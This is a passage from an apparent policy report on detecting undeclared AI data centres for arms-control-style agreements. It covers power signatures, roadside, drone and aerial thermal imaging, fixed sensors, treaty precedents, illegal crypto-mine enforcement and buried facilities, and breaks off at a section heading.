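Operators have good reasons to smooth their power use even if they have nothing to hide. According to NVIDIA, power stations can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, and changes in demand may cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers. Its GB200 systems include minimum power levels and limits on how fast power can change. Utilities can also set such limits as a condition of supply. Swings also waste energy. Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter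 Power Conversion Efficiency*, calculated that a load swinging once a second lowers the efficiency of a rack's power conversion by 0.9%, or by 1.7% if the final step down to the chip's voltage is included.

Power swings are therefore likely to become a less useful clue as operators adopt newer equipment, even if no one tries to hide a site. They could remain more useful against a violator who has only old chips and connects them to the grid without smoothing. But a violator worried about detection could use the same smoothing software as everyone else without making inspectors suspicious.

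### The missing experiment

None of the experiments on graphics cards measured the emissions of a working AI data centre from outside. In *Are you secretly training AI?*, Cankaya (2024) argues that combining several physical signs would make large training sites detectable even if an owner could mask each sign individually. He describes the work as theoretical and presents no measurements.

The basic experiment would be fairly simple with an operator's cooperation. Researchers would place identical receivers about 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 metres from the outer wall, on several sides of the building. They would also record mains-frequency magnetic fields at those distances and measure the voltage at sockets on the same local grid. The operator would log the site's power and alternate between idling, answering users' requests, and training with and without smoothing. The idle periods are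 essential because they would show how much of the signal comes from the neighbourhood.

The people analysing the recordings should not see the log. If they had to judge whether the site was training or idle in each of 20 separate hours, they would get 15 or more right by guessing only about once in 50 attempts. Repeating the test at each distance would show where the signal became useless. The test should also include data-centre chips in ordinary racks and in shielded ones, since the published experiments used neither.

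Success would show only that receivers can watch a known site. To test whether they can find an unknown one, the researchers would have to make the same measurements around ordinary data centres, offices, factories and blocks of flats, and then ask the analysts which recordings came from AI sites. If the radio signal from an unshielded site was lost in background noise within 30 metres, receivers would be of little use except at the fence. If analysts could still recognise it at 300 metres, searchers could check many suspect buildings from public roads without anyone's permission.

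## Sensors on roads, on aircraft and at fixed sites

A camera 200 metres from a building shows details that no thermal satellite can, and a meter inside the fence measures the site's power directly. But the closer an instrument is to the site, the less ground it covers in a day and the more cooperation it requires from the state or company being observed.

### Thermal cameras on vehicles

The best-known thermal search from a vehicle, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), was for cannabis. At 3:20 a.m. on 16 January 1992, a federal agent and a colleague in Florence, Oregon, pointed a thermal camera at Danny Kyllo's home, one of three in the same building. They scanned it for a few minutes from the passenger seat of a car across the street and from the street behind. The garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the home and much warmer than the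 neighbouring homes. A judge issued a search warrant, and agents found more than 100 cannabis plants growing under high-intensity lamps.

Conditions favoured the agents. They scanned Kyllo's house hours after sunset and could compare it with the adjoining homes. They already had informants' tips and his utility bills. The case therefore shows that a roadside camera can help confirm a suspicion, but nobody counted how many houses with garages warm for innocent reasons would have looked the same.

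Essess, a company that grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the same kind of camera on a much larger scale. Its cars photographed buildings at night to find where heat leaked out. Matheson's *Drive-by Heat Mapping* describes a roof rig with several long-wave cameras and a laser scanner. The company added the scanner because its software couldn't tell buildings from the trees in front of them. The method, which comes partly from Long Phan's MIT thesis, *Automated Rapid Thermal Imaging Systems Technology*, combines many overlapping images into one sharper image. This let Essess use cameras costing about $1,000 instead of $40,000. According to American Scientist, the MIT project mapped all of Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a proof of concept. The city covers six square miles, about the area of one SatVu scene.

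Claims about the speed of such surveys differ widely. Essess told Matheson that its cars mapped thousands of buildings an hour. MIT Technology Review's *How to Create Thermal Images for Millions of Homes* (2013) reports thousands of images a day for Sagewell, a rival company. The best-documented figures come from ESTCP, a US Defense Department programme that tests energy technology. At Scott Air Force Base in Illinois, an Essess car photographed 278 buildings in just under four hours, or about 70 an hour. ESTCP's summary of tests at two bases gives a rate of more than 100 an hour. Houses along a street are closer together than buildings on a base, which may explain part of the gap.

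At 70 to 100 buildings an hour, one car could photograph 560 to 800 in eight hours of darkness. A country with a million sizeable buildings would need 1,250 to 1,800 nights of work by a single car, so a hundred cars could finish in two or three weeks if the buildings were as close together as on a military base. Real distances would make the search several times longer, but it would still be practical for a government searching its own territory, or for inspectors whom an agreement allows to use the roads.

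The Essess surveys provide good evidence about speed but little about detection. The company measured the temperatures of walls, windows and doors, and ESTCP judged it on how quickly it worked and how much energy the repairs would save. Nobody asked the analysts to work out what was inside a building. The cameras also needed recalibrating every day, which matters when comparing the same building on different nights.

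Domestic law can limit these surveys. In Kyllo's case, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that the thermal scan of his home was a search and normally required a warrant, because the agents had used a device "not in general public use" to learn about the inside of the home. The Court distinguished this from an earlier case in which it had allowed enhanced aerial photography of a Dow Chemical plant. The ruling therefore clearly protects a few servers in someone's garage, but doesn't clearly protect an industrial building with 1,000 chips. Phone attachments have since made thermal cameras common, so it is now harder to argue that they are not in general public use.

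### A 1 MW site seen from 200 metres

Consider a site with about 1,000 H100-equivalents that draws 1 MW and cools itself with outside air. If the air warms by 12 K on its way through the cooling equipment, the fans must expel

$$\dot m=\frac{P}{c_p\,\Delta T}=\frac{10^6\ \text{W}}{1005\ \text{J/kg K}\times 12\ \text{K}}\approx 83\ \text{kg/s}$$

where $P$ is the heat and $c_p$ the specific heat of air. That is about 70 cubic metres of air every second. At an outlet speed of 7 metres per second, it would take sixteen fans, each 90 centimetres across.

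Suppose that the fans are on top of two chillers standing end to end, each 10 metres long, 2.5 metres wide and 2.5 metres high. The camera in the ESTCP tests had 640 pixels across a 45-degree view, so at 200 metres each pixel covers

$$\frac{2\times 200\ \text{m}\times\tan 22.5^\circ}{640}\approx 0.26\ \text{m}$$

The sides of the chillers would fill about 740 pixels. Seen from above by HotSat-2, the same equipment would fill only four.

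The camera would hardly detect the 83 kilograms of warm air, which is nearly transparent in the long-wave band. It also couldn't view the inside of the outlets from road level. It would mainly detect the metal coils on the sides of the chillers, which have to be hotter than the air they warm. If the coils were 10 K warmer than their surroundings, the contrast would be ample, since *Design and deployment of an infrared video monitoring system*, by Koetje, Palmsten and Harrison, describes an uncooled river-monitoring camera that can resolve differences below 0.04 K.

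The exhaust would also warm surfaces in its path, but only nearby ones. The excess temperature in the middle of a round jet of air falls to about half its value at the outlet after ten outlet widths, here 9 metres, and to about a tenth after 45 metres. Wind would shorten these distances.

An analyst could conclude from such an image that the building has a large cooling plant and that the plant is running. As with a satellite image, the analyst could not tell how much power the site uses or what the plant is cooling.

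Obstacles matter more than distance:

- **A wall.** A wall 3 metres high, 10 metres in front of the chillers, would hide them completely from a camera on a car roof. To see their upper halves over the wall, the camera would have to be about 36 metres above the road.
- **The edge of a roof.** If the chillers were on a roof 8 metres high and 10 metres back from the edge, a car 200 metres away would see all but the lowest 30 centimetres. From 30 metres away, the roof edge would hide nearly three-quarters of their height, so the more distant road gives the better view.
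- **A hill.** It blocks the infrared entirely and most of the gigahertz radio signal, leaving only indirect clues such as a power line.
- **A set-back fence.** If the fence kept the car 1 kilometre away, the chillers would fill only about 30 pixels. A lens with a fifth of the field of view would restore the detail, but the car would have to stop and aim it, and turbulence in the air would make the image flicker.

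A radio receiver in the same car would be far less dependable. By the calculation in the previous section, at about 190 metres in the open, the combined signal from 1,000 chips is as strong as the usable signal from a single graphics card. If the building weakens the signal by 30 dB, that distance falls to 6 metres. A car that passes in 30 seconds also collects much less signal than one that parks for an hour. Receivers are therefore better suited to checking a short list of suspect buildings than to surveying street by street.

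### Drones and aircraft

A drone can rise above the wall in this example and look at the chillers from an angle. Koopmanschap and Barten expect aerial cameras to resolve details of a few centimetres, and the angled view would show vents and equipment on the sides of buildings that a satellite overhead would miss. For a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents whose owner makes no effort to hide it, they rate aerial surveillance as partly effective and satellites as ineffective. The aerial rating is a judgement rather than a test result, and a sharper picture of an ordinary chiller may still not show what it cools.

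Unlike satellites, aircraft can fly below the clouds that block infrared from orbit, and they can arrive when thermal contrast is best, such as just before dawn. Drones can also return to a site on irregular dates. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) points out that unpredictable routes make violations harder to conceal. Police in several countries already use drones to look for illegal cryptocurrency miners.

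The area covered in a day depends on the width of the camera's view and the speed of flight. At a height of 100 metres, the camera from the ESTCP tests would photograph a strip about 83 metres wide. A drone carrying it at 10 metres per second would cover 3 square kilometres an hour, or 15 in a day with five hours in the air. An aeroplane flying at 60 metres per second, with a camera that photographs a strip 160 metres wide (640 pixels of 25 centimetres each), would cover about 35 square kilometres an hour, or perhaps 200 a day after allowing for turns and overlapping strips. A hundred such aeroplanes would need about 16 months to photograph all of China once, but one could cover a large city and its suburbs in a few weeks.

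The searched state can still close its airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this weakens aerial surveillance most against the most likely owners of large hidden sites. The German publication suggests partly solving this by having the parties agree to the flights in the treaty itself, so that the observed state doesn't have to cooperate actively each time.

### Fixed sensors

A fixed thermal camera at the fence covers only one site, but it can record around the clock. The river camera of Koetje and colleagues, for example, records 30 images a second. A fixed camera could test whether a data centre can be identified by a steady temperature difference between its cooling equipment and the outside air. Two weeks of recordings, with a thermometer beside the camera, would be enough for the test, but a refrigerated warehouse would also show a steady difference.

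A meter on the supply cables at the substation measures the whole site's power use and, if it is fast enough, the regular changes in power caused by training. Wasil and colleagues suggest obtaining such data by spying on the grid's records or placing measuring devices on the grid. They would use the energy data to estimate how much computing the site does, but they expect the estimate to be too coarse to detect anything except large violations, partly because newer chips do far more computing per megawatt.

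Sensors at the cooling outlet measure the flow and temperature of the air or water that carries the heat away, so inspectors can calculate the heat by using the formula from the roadside example in reverse. Evaporative towers also need a humidity measurement, because vapour carries away much of their heat. With an error of 5% in the flow and half a degree in the 12 K temperature rise, the result would be within about 10% of the true value. Inspectors can compare it with the electricity meter's reading, since nearly all the electricity becomes heat. If the meter showed 1 MW and the outlets 1.5 MW, the site would have another power supply.

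| Equipment | What it measures | Useful distance | Coverage in a day | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camera on a vehicle | Temperature of walls and cooling equipment | A few hundred metres with a clear view | 560–800 buildings | Use of the roads, sometimes a warrant |
| Radio receiver on a vehicle | Emissions from chips | Not measured at any data centre | A few sites, parked for an hour at each | Use of the roads |
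| Thermal camera on a drone | Temperature of roofs, vents and sides | About 100 metres | 15 km² | Access to the airspace |
| Thermal camera on an aeroplane | The same, with larger pixels | One to several kilometres | 200 km² | Right of overflight |
| Thermal camera at the fence | Temperature through day and night | A few hundred metres | One site | Land beside the site, usually the host's consent |
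| Meter at the substation | Power of the whole site | On the supply cables | One site | The utility or the host |
| Sensors at the cooling outlet | Heat released | In the flow of air or water | One site | The operator |

Two nuclear powers have already accepted permanent monitoring equipment at sensitive sites. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each monitored the gates of a missile factory in the other country. The German Federal Foreign Office reports that up to 30 inspectors lived at each site, where they could patrol the perimeter, weigh and measure what left, and use infrared profiling and X-rays. The inspections ended in May 2001 as planned, and the treaty ended in 2019 after the United States withdrew.

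The monitoring cost about half as much as the safeguards budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which covered more than 900 nuclear facilities at the time. It was designed for missile stages several metres long, whereas a server with eight AI chips fits in a van. A guarded gate would be more likely to reveal the arrival of a thousand servers than the removal of a few.

### What earlier treaties allowed

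In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a legal basis for monitoring each other from outside. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reproduces a State Department account of the two agreements they signed, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive weapons. Both relied on this kind of monitoring, which they call "national technical means". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *SALT I Interim Agreement* gives the full text of the interim agreement. Article V forbids each side to interfere with the other's national technical means, or to use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede them.

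That article protects national technical means only when states use them consistently with international law, which covers a satellite but would not cover a drone that enters closed airspace without consent. The article also exempts existing practices in construction, assembly and overhaul. An equivalent rule for data centres would have to define ordinary practice, since many operators screen their cooling equipment, shield their servers or smooth their power use for commercial reasons. The negotiators already saw this difficulty in 1972. Six days before the signing, under a heading about covered facilities, the US delegation stressed that the article applied in particular to places where submarines were fitted out or berthed.

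The interim agreement was to last five years. Talks on SALT II, a long-term treaty meant to replace it, began in November 1972, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2021). The agreement expired in 1977 before the talks had finished, though both sides said they would keep observing it. They signed SALT II in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Later arms treaties repeated the two promises. New START, the last of these treaties between Washington and Moscow, expired in February 2026.

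The Open Skies Treaty went further by letting its members fly over one another's territory. According to the Congressional Research Service (2016), the observed state receives 72 hours' notice and can propose a different route because of weather or flight safety, but it can't put any area off limits. The treaty allows infrared scanners a ground resolution of 50 centimetres, which it defines as the smallest gap at which two objects still appear separate (text reproduced by NTI). The pixels therefore have to be about 25 centimetres wide or less, which would be sharp enough to show each of the sixteen fans in the roadside example. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that the United States could use such scanners on its OC-135 aircraft.

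The notice period would weaken a search for heat, because chillers cool within hours of stopping and an operator could pause the work before the aircraft arrived. The fans and transformers would still be there to photograph. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* emphasises that the flights are open to states without their own satellites. Under an AI agreement with many members, smaller states could therefore check for themselves instead of relying on American or Chinese images. The United States left Open Skies in November 2020 and Russia left in December 2021. The treaty remains in force among the other members, but China never joined.

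The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the most detailed rules for sensors on the ground. Inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a nuclear explosion if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council approve. The permitted techniques include infrared imaging from the ground and the air, mapping of magnetic fields, ground-penetrating radar, and monitoring for aftershocks. Several of these could also help find a data centre. The inspected state may restrict access to sensitive places within the area.

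No such inspection has taken place, because the treaty isn't in force. 44 named states must ratify it first, and some, including the United States and China, haven't. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The organisation preparing for the treaty has practised inspections, including a large exercise in Jordan in 2014, so the methods have been tested in the field. In a real inspection, inspectors would start with a rough location from seismic stations. For an undeclared data centre, some other source would have to narrow the search to 1,000 square kilometres first.

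### The conflict between detection and secrecy

Xiao and colleagues' experiments with single graphics cards suggest that a receiver that can confirm AI work may also reveal the model's design. An owner would have good reason to refuse to have one beside the racks, especially if it belonged to a rival state.

This conflict is mostly about declared sites. A receiver on a road would reveal little about a model, because the signals of thousands of chips blur together. Searchers don't need to know what an undeclared cluster computes, because its existence is already a violation. But searchers would also examine innocent buildings, including military ones. A camera at the fence of a military base shows when equipment is running, and governments may want to keep even that secret.

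One way to limit what the sensors reveal about a model is to make them deliberately coarse. The power swings of training repeat up to about three times a second, so a meter needs at least six readings a second to follow them. Xiao and colleagues' recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average. A meter limited to ten readings a second would take about one reading in that time, so it would blend the layers together but still capture the training rhythm. A simple electrical filter could enforce the limit, and the host could check it. The length of each training step would still give some indication of the model's size. There seems to be no published test of such a filter at an AI data centre. Open Skies applied the general idea by capping the sharpness of every sensor and letting the other members inspect the equipment.

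Coarse measurements may not be enough to check every rule, however. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that inspectors can learn little about whether an operator is running a prohibited model from figures such as total computing or the share used for training. He proposes recording evidence of every piece of work at a declared site and restricting what leaves the building. Confidential data could not leave, even in encrypted form. Inspectors would receive only digital fingerprints of the records, but could later require the operator to feed a random sample of the originals into an isolated computer, which would give an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

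Cankaya would also install radio and acoustic sensors to catch suspicious signals from the servers, and these would send the inspecting side only an alarm. A sensor that reported "alarm" or "no alarm" once an hour could transmit at most 8,760 bits a year, about one kilobyte, which is far too little to leak a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights, since that takes up 200 gigabytes. But an alarm wouldn't show its cause, which might as easily be a faulty sensor as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm, because an agreement that treated every fault as cheating would soon collapse.

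The parties also have to trust the equipment. The host may suspect that a sensor secretly records more than it should, and the inspecting side may suspect that the host has altered it. One answer is to build the equipment together, as British and Norwegian researchers did for nuclear disarmament. They built and tested prototypes of a detector that measures the radiation from a sealed container and shows only a green or a red light. But the two countries are allies, and Norway has no nuclear weapons. Cankaya instead assumes that the United States and China would never trust a chip that the other had made. In his design, both sides inspect the simple analogue parts, each relies only on digital devices that it built itself, and the two sides compare results. His paper is a working draft, and he wants critics to look for flaws in the design on paper before anyone tries to break the system in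 a laboratory.

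## What the hunt for illegal cryptocurrency mines shows

The search for illegal bitcoin mines is the closest real test of a physical search for AI chips. Nobody has run a blind search for hidden AI sites, but police in several countries have spent years looking for hidden mines. A bitcoin mine is a group of specialised computers that repeat one calculation trillions of times a second and earn coins when one finds a valid result. Like AI servers, the machines usually run day and night and turn their electricity into heat. Operators hide mines when the law bans mining or when they steal the power, and the authorities look for them by their heat and electricity use.

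### Malaysia's campaign

Mining is legal in Malaysia if the operator has the required licences and pays for the electricity, but many operators bypass the meter. *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025), a Bloomberg article reprinted in The Star, describes how the authorities search for them. Drones with thermal cameras fly over rows of shops and abandoned houses, looking for unexpected warmth, while police on the ground carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. The authorities also watch smart meters for anomalies, according to TodayOnChain. Some mines are found after neighbours complain about strange bird noises, which turn out to be recordings that cover the sound of the machines.

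Tenaga Nasional (TNB), the state-owned electricity company, told parliament it had detected 13,827 premises suspected of illegal mining, according to DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025). The energy ministry put TNB's losses at about $1.1 billion between 2020 and August 2025. Cases rose from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024, according to Antena 3's *Cum fură minerii ilegali de Bitcoin curent*, and reached about 3,000 in the first nine months of 2025. The rise could reflect more mining, more searching or both.

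According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026), the deputy home minister told parliament that police had seized 75,578 machines and made 629 arrests in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026. That is about 25 machines per raid, which together draw about 80 kW at a typical 3.3 kW each. A site with 100 H100-equivalents, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider indistinguishable from outside, draws slightly more. The Malaysian authorities have therefore found thousands of sites far below the 10 MW limit for satellite photographs.

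It is much less clear that they found the mines by their heat. Bloomberg doesn't report how many the drones discovered, and the largest count comes from the electricity company, which suggests that meters and inspections found many of them. Theft also gives a utility a clue that it wouldn't get from a paying customer. The utility can compare the power entering a neighbourhood with the total on its customers' meters, and an unexplained gap points to someone bypassing a meter.

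Miners have adapted by installing heat shields and moving between empty shops and houses. In July 2026, police in the state of Johor found 71 machines in three rented houses and a rented shop, where the miners had been operating for only about a month, according to Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026). Raids don't necessarily clear a town. The same month, police seized 62 machines from two mines in Seri Iskandar, according to The Star's *Perak Tengah cops seize 62 crypto mining rigs over RM60,000 electricity theft* (2026). They found 48 more there in November, according to Astro Awani's *48 mesin bitcoin dirampas di Seri Iskandar*. Either new mines had opened or the July search had missed some.

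### How long mines run before police find them

The loss figures give a rough estimate of how long mines run before anyone discovers them. TNB estimated that the 71 machines in Johor had cost it RM67,502 (about $16,600) in roughly a month, or RM950 per machine. Malay Mail also reports that Johor police had seized 158 machines at 16 premises between January 2025 and June 2026, with losses of nearly RM1 million. At RM950 a month each, those machines would have run for almost seven months on average.

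The national figures suggest an even longer time. Losses of $1.1 billion at 13,827 premises average about $80,000 each. If a typical site had 25 machines, as in the police raids, it would take about 14 months to steal that much electricity. Both estimates depend on TNB's own loss figures, and the national one would be shorter if the average mine were larger.

A hidden AI site could still complete two 100-day training runs in seven months. A utility can recover much of its losses through a search that eventually finds most sites, but under an AI agreement, such a search might come too late to prevent the violation.

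### Larger mines in Thailand and hidden ones in Iran

Thai investigators have found mines closer to the size that matters for AI agreements. In 2025 they broke up three networks and seized more than 6,390 machines, according to Antena 3. One network had about 1,900 machines in several warehouses, which would draw about 6 MW, as much as one of the 5,000-chip sites in Scher and Thiergart's scenario. But it was paying only a small part of its electricity bill, so the case doesn't show that investigators would have noticed a 6 MW customer who paid in full.

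Iran has an official estimate of how many mining machines it has, to compare with the number found. MEXC's *Iran Menyiapkan Rencana Penindakan Baru yang Menargetkan Penambangan Kripto Ilegal*, an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, reports that Iranian authorities estimated that 427,000 machines were active, drawing more than 1,400 MW, and that over 95% were unlicensed. Inspectors in Tehran province had found 104 mines with 1,465 machines, about 14 per mine. The head of the province's electricity distributor said that some operators buried their machines or posed as factories to get cheap power.

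Odoğlu (2026), in *İran polisi*, reports that Iranian police later seized 7,556 machines in four months. That is less than 2% of 427,000, but the total had probably fallen by then. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimates that Iran's mining capacity dropped from about 9 to 2 exahashes per second (EH/s, or $10^{18}$ calculations per second) after American and Israeli strikes in February. If the number of machines fell in proportion, the police seized about 8% of them.

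Neither percentage is a reliable detection rate, because estimates of the total differ widely. MEXC cites a report that Iran had 4.2% of the world's bitcoin computing, whereas Philpot puts its peak share below 1%. Iran also depends partly on informants and offers rewards for tips (Combs, 2026, *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn*).

### China's mines after the ban

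China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, when it had about a third of the world's capacity. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the country's measured share fell to practically zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.29% in September and was 21.11% in January 2022.

The Cambridge researchers estimated each country's share of mining from miners' internet addresses, not by looking for buildings. Most miners join pools, which combine their customers' computing and share out the rewards, and a miner's machines connect to the pool's servers over the internet. Several pools used their customers' internet addresses to tell the researchers how much of their computing came from each country. These pools handled only 32% to 38% of the world's mining, and the researchers assumed that the rest had the same distribution, according to the Cambridge Centre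 for Alternative Finance.

Miners can easily disguise their internet addresses by connecting through a server in another country. The researchers found persistently high shares for Germany and Ireland, at 3.06% and 1.97%, although they knew of no meaningful mining in either country. They also doubted that Chinese miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in one month. They thought it more likely that many miners had never stopped, and had used foreign servers to hide their location until the immediate danger passed.

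Their figures support this explanation. The reported shares imply that world capacity grew by 16 EH/s, from about 121 in August to 137 in September, while China's reported capacity rose by 30 EH/s. New Chinese machines could account for China's whole increase only if other countries had lost about 14 EH/s in that month. More plausibly, much of the increase came from machines that were counted under other countries in August.

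But the ban did shut down many machines at first. World bitcoin mining capacity fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, less than a third of its level that December. This figure is calculated from how quickly the whole network finds valid results, so disguised addresses don't affect it. So China's true share in summer 2021 was probably well below its level before the ban, but not zero.

More recent estimates suggest that mining in China never ended. South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) reports that Hashrate Index, run by the mining company Luxor, put China's share at 14% in October 2025. Philpot's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is 12.2%. According to *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), Hashrate Index combines data from pools with data on machine sales and on the software that miners install. It therefore depends less on internet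 addresses. CryptoQuant, another data company, estimated China's share at 15% to 20% in 2025. Estimates vary even where mining is legal. Kommersant's *Крипта стоит на месте* puts Russia's share at 13% to 17%, depending on the method.

Sales figures provide a separate check. China's share of revenue at Canaan, a maker of mining machines, rose from 2.8% in 2022 to 30.3% in 2024, according to AllMind AI's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, a summary of a Reuters report. This supports Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips, because the trend was visible in a manufacturer's accounts without anyone finding a mine. The accounts don't show where the machines went, however. Industry sources often mention Xinjiang, but that region covers 1.6 million square kilometres, and TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) found no firm confirmation.

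Kommersant reports that Russia's mines have a capacity of 2.3 to 2.7 GW and do about 15.5% of world mining. At the same efficiency, China's 14% would need more than 2 GW, which is over 300 times the power of a site with 5,000 H100s. Local officials may know about some of China's mines and tolerate them, especially where they use cheap electricity that has few other buyers, so the mines' survival doesn't prove that the authorities can't find them. But if China's government can't find this much prohibited computing on its own territory, a foreign verifier has little hope of finding a single site.

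### How an AI site differs from a mine

Several differences should make a large AI site easier to find than an illegal mine. Frances, in *Bitcoin News Today*, cites an estimate of $8 million to $15 million per megawatt for AI infrastructure, compared with $700,000 to $1 million for mining. A 6 MW AI site would cost $48 million to $90 million instead of $4 million to $6 million, so its owner couldn't abandon it every few months. The chips in a training cluster also need fast connections to one another, which favours putting them in one building, whereas mining machines work independently and can be spread over a dozen rented houses. AI chips are also scarcer than mining machines, which makes them easier to track.

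Mines need very little internet capacity. ILNA's *کشف و ضبط مرکز غیرمجاز استخراج رمز ارز* describes 110 machines in a commercial unit in Tehran, where police also found a Starlink satellite terminal. An AI training cluster that works alone can also load its data once and then exchange little with the outside, so data traffic may not distinguish it from a mine. Traffic would be a better clue when several sites share one training run.

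Mines can also shut down within moments when electricity is scarce. Luxor's Ethan Vera, whom Philpot quotes, says that the AI sites replacing them can't yet do this. A hidden training site differs less from a mine in this respect, because it has no customers waiting for answers and can resume from a saved copy of the model.

Other differences favour the owner of an AI site. A state can pay for the electricity or generate it, so a utility would have no theft to detect. It can also spend far more on concealment than someone who rents a house for a month. The Malaysian campaign can succeed by finding many of several thousand mines, but a verifier who found nine of ten hidden AI clusters might still miss the most important one.

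The biggest difference is who controls the territory. Malaysian police could fly drones over any neighbourhood and enter a building once they had grounds for suspicion, and TNB owned the meters. Malaysia's experience is therefore good evidence of what a government could do against a private company that broke an AI agreement within its borders. A foreign verifier would have that access only if the agreement granted it, and the local police might be protecting the site.

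Venezuela shows how selectively a state can enforce its own ban. Its government reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet Philpot estimates that capacity there rose from 5 to 6 EH/s between March and June. That increase is small enough to be an error in the estimates. However, a specialist he cites attributes most of the country's mining to the state, which continues to mine while cracking down on private operators. A government's domestic raids would therefore be poor evidence that it had no hidden sites of its own.

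### The mines nobody found

None of these campaigns shows how many mines the authorities missed. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, told DW that TNB's loss figure is probably a lower bound because it covers only premises that inspectors found. The number of raids could rise whether the authorities were finding most mines or only a small fraction of a growing total.

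Better records would allow an estimate. For each mine, the authorities would need to note what first led them there, such as a drone image, a meter reading or a neighbour's call. News reports often omit this. Malay Mail's *Police seize 75 bitcoin mining machines in Teluk Intan power theft raid* (2026), for example, doesn't explain why police chose that building. The authorities should also record the mine's power, how long it had been running and whether its operators paid for the electricity. They should list every building they inspected without finding a mine too, which would show how many false alarms each method produced.

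If two methods searched the same area independently, the overlap between their discoveries would indicate how many mines both had missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. If the first method finds $n_1$ mines, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same, the total is roughly

$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose drones found 300 mines in a city and meters found 400, with 60 on both lists. If the two searches were independent, the city would have about 2,000 mines, of which the authorities would have found 640. The true total would be higher if some mines were hard to detect with either method, for instance because they were well shielded and their operators paid for the electricity. It would also be higher if police sent drones mainly to streets where meter readings already looked suspicious, because the two lists would then overlap more.

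## Facilities underground and under water

Some of Iran's illegal cryptocurrency miners buried their machines, which hid the hardware but didn't reduce the heat. Burying or sinking a data centre only changes where the heat comes out, so searchers have to look for different clues.

### Where a buried site's heat goes

In a year, a 10 MW site gives off

$$Q=10^7\ \text{W}\times 3.16\times10^7\ \text{s}\approx 3.2\times10^{14}\ \text{J}$$

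A cubic metre of typical rock takes up about 2.25 million joules for each kelvin that it warms. If the surrounding rock warmed by 20 K, storing the year's heat would take

$$V=\frac{3.2\times10^{14}\ \text{J}}{2.25\times10^{6}\ \text{J/m}^3\text{K}\times 20\ \text{K}}\approx 7\times10^6\ \text{m}^3$$

of rock, or a cube with sides of about 190 metres.

Heat moves through rock too slowly to reach most of that cube. In a time $t$ it travels roughly $\sqrt{4\alpha t}$, or 11 metres in a year, where $\alpha$ is the rock's thermal diffusivity, about $10^{-6}$ m²/s. Suppose the site occupies a cavern 50 metres long, 40 wide and 10 high. Even if the walls, floor and ceiling stayed 20 K above the rock's original temperature, the rock would absorb only about 50 kW on average over the first year, or 0.5% of the site's heat. A tunnel 10 metres wide would have to be more than 20 km long to absorb all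 of it.

The owner therefore has to release nearly all the heat through vents or into flowing water. If air warms by 10 K as it passes through the site, about 830 cubic metres must leave every second. At 10 metres per second, this requires a shaft about 10 metres across, and another of the same size to let fresh air in. Water carries much more heat per unit volume, so 240 litres per second would be enough for the same temperature rise. A river flowing at 50 cubic metres per second would warm by only 0.05 K once the water had mixed. Searchers would be more likely to notice the warm water close to the outlet, or the pumps and pipes.

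A thermal image of the ground above the cavern would not help, because heat takes about 20 years to travel through 50 metres of rock.

Payne Institute's *Infrared Anomaly Near Fordow* (2025) describes a hot spot that two satellites recorded, 26 minutes apart, near Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant on the night of the American bombing in June 2025. Its temperature was about 1,200 K and it radiated 2 MW, as much as about 17 square metres of flame would at that temperature. It was some 3 km north of the plant, and the institute thinks it was most likely an air-defence site on fire or exploding. The cooling equipment in the earlier 10 MW illustration radiates only 30 kW more than its surroundings, so we can learn almost nothing from this detection about whether satellites could find a data centre's vents.

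### Looking for signs of digging

The cavern in this example has a volume of 20,000 cubic metres. Rock takes up about 50% more space once broken, so the builders would have to remove around 30,000 cubic metres, or 2,000 truckloads of 15 cubic metres each, plus the rock from any access tunnels. Satellites can photograph the spoil heaps, new roads and tunnel entrances.

*Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999) describes how radar can reveal underground digging. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, wrote the report for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The ground over a new tunnel slowly sinks. At Willington Quay in England, a tunnel 4.25 metres wide and 13.4 metres deep in clay lowered the surface by 2.2 cm after 23 days and 8 cm after 504 days. A radar satellite can measure such changes by comparing the waves that the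 ground reflects on two dates. The method works best for tunnels in soil, within a few tens of metres of the surface. A deep cavern in hard rock would cause much less movement, and an owner who reused an old mine might not need to dig much.

### Detecting a working underground site

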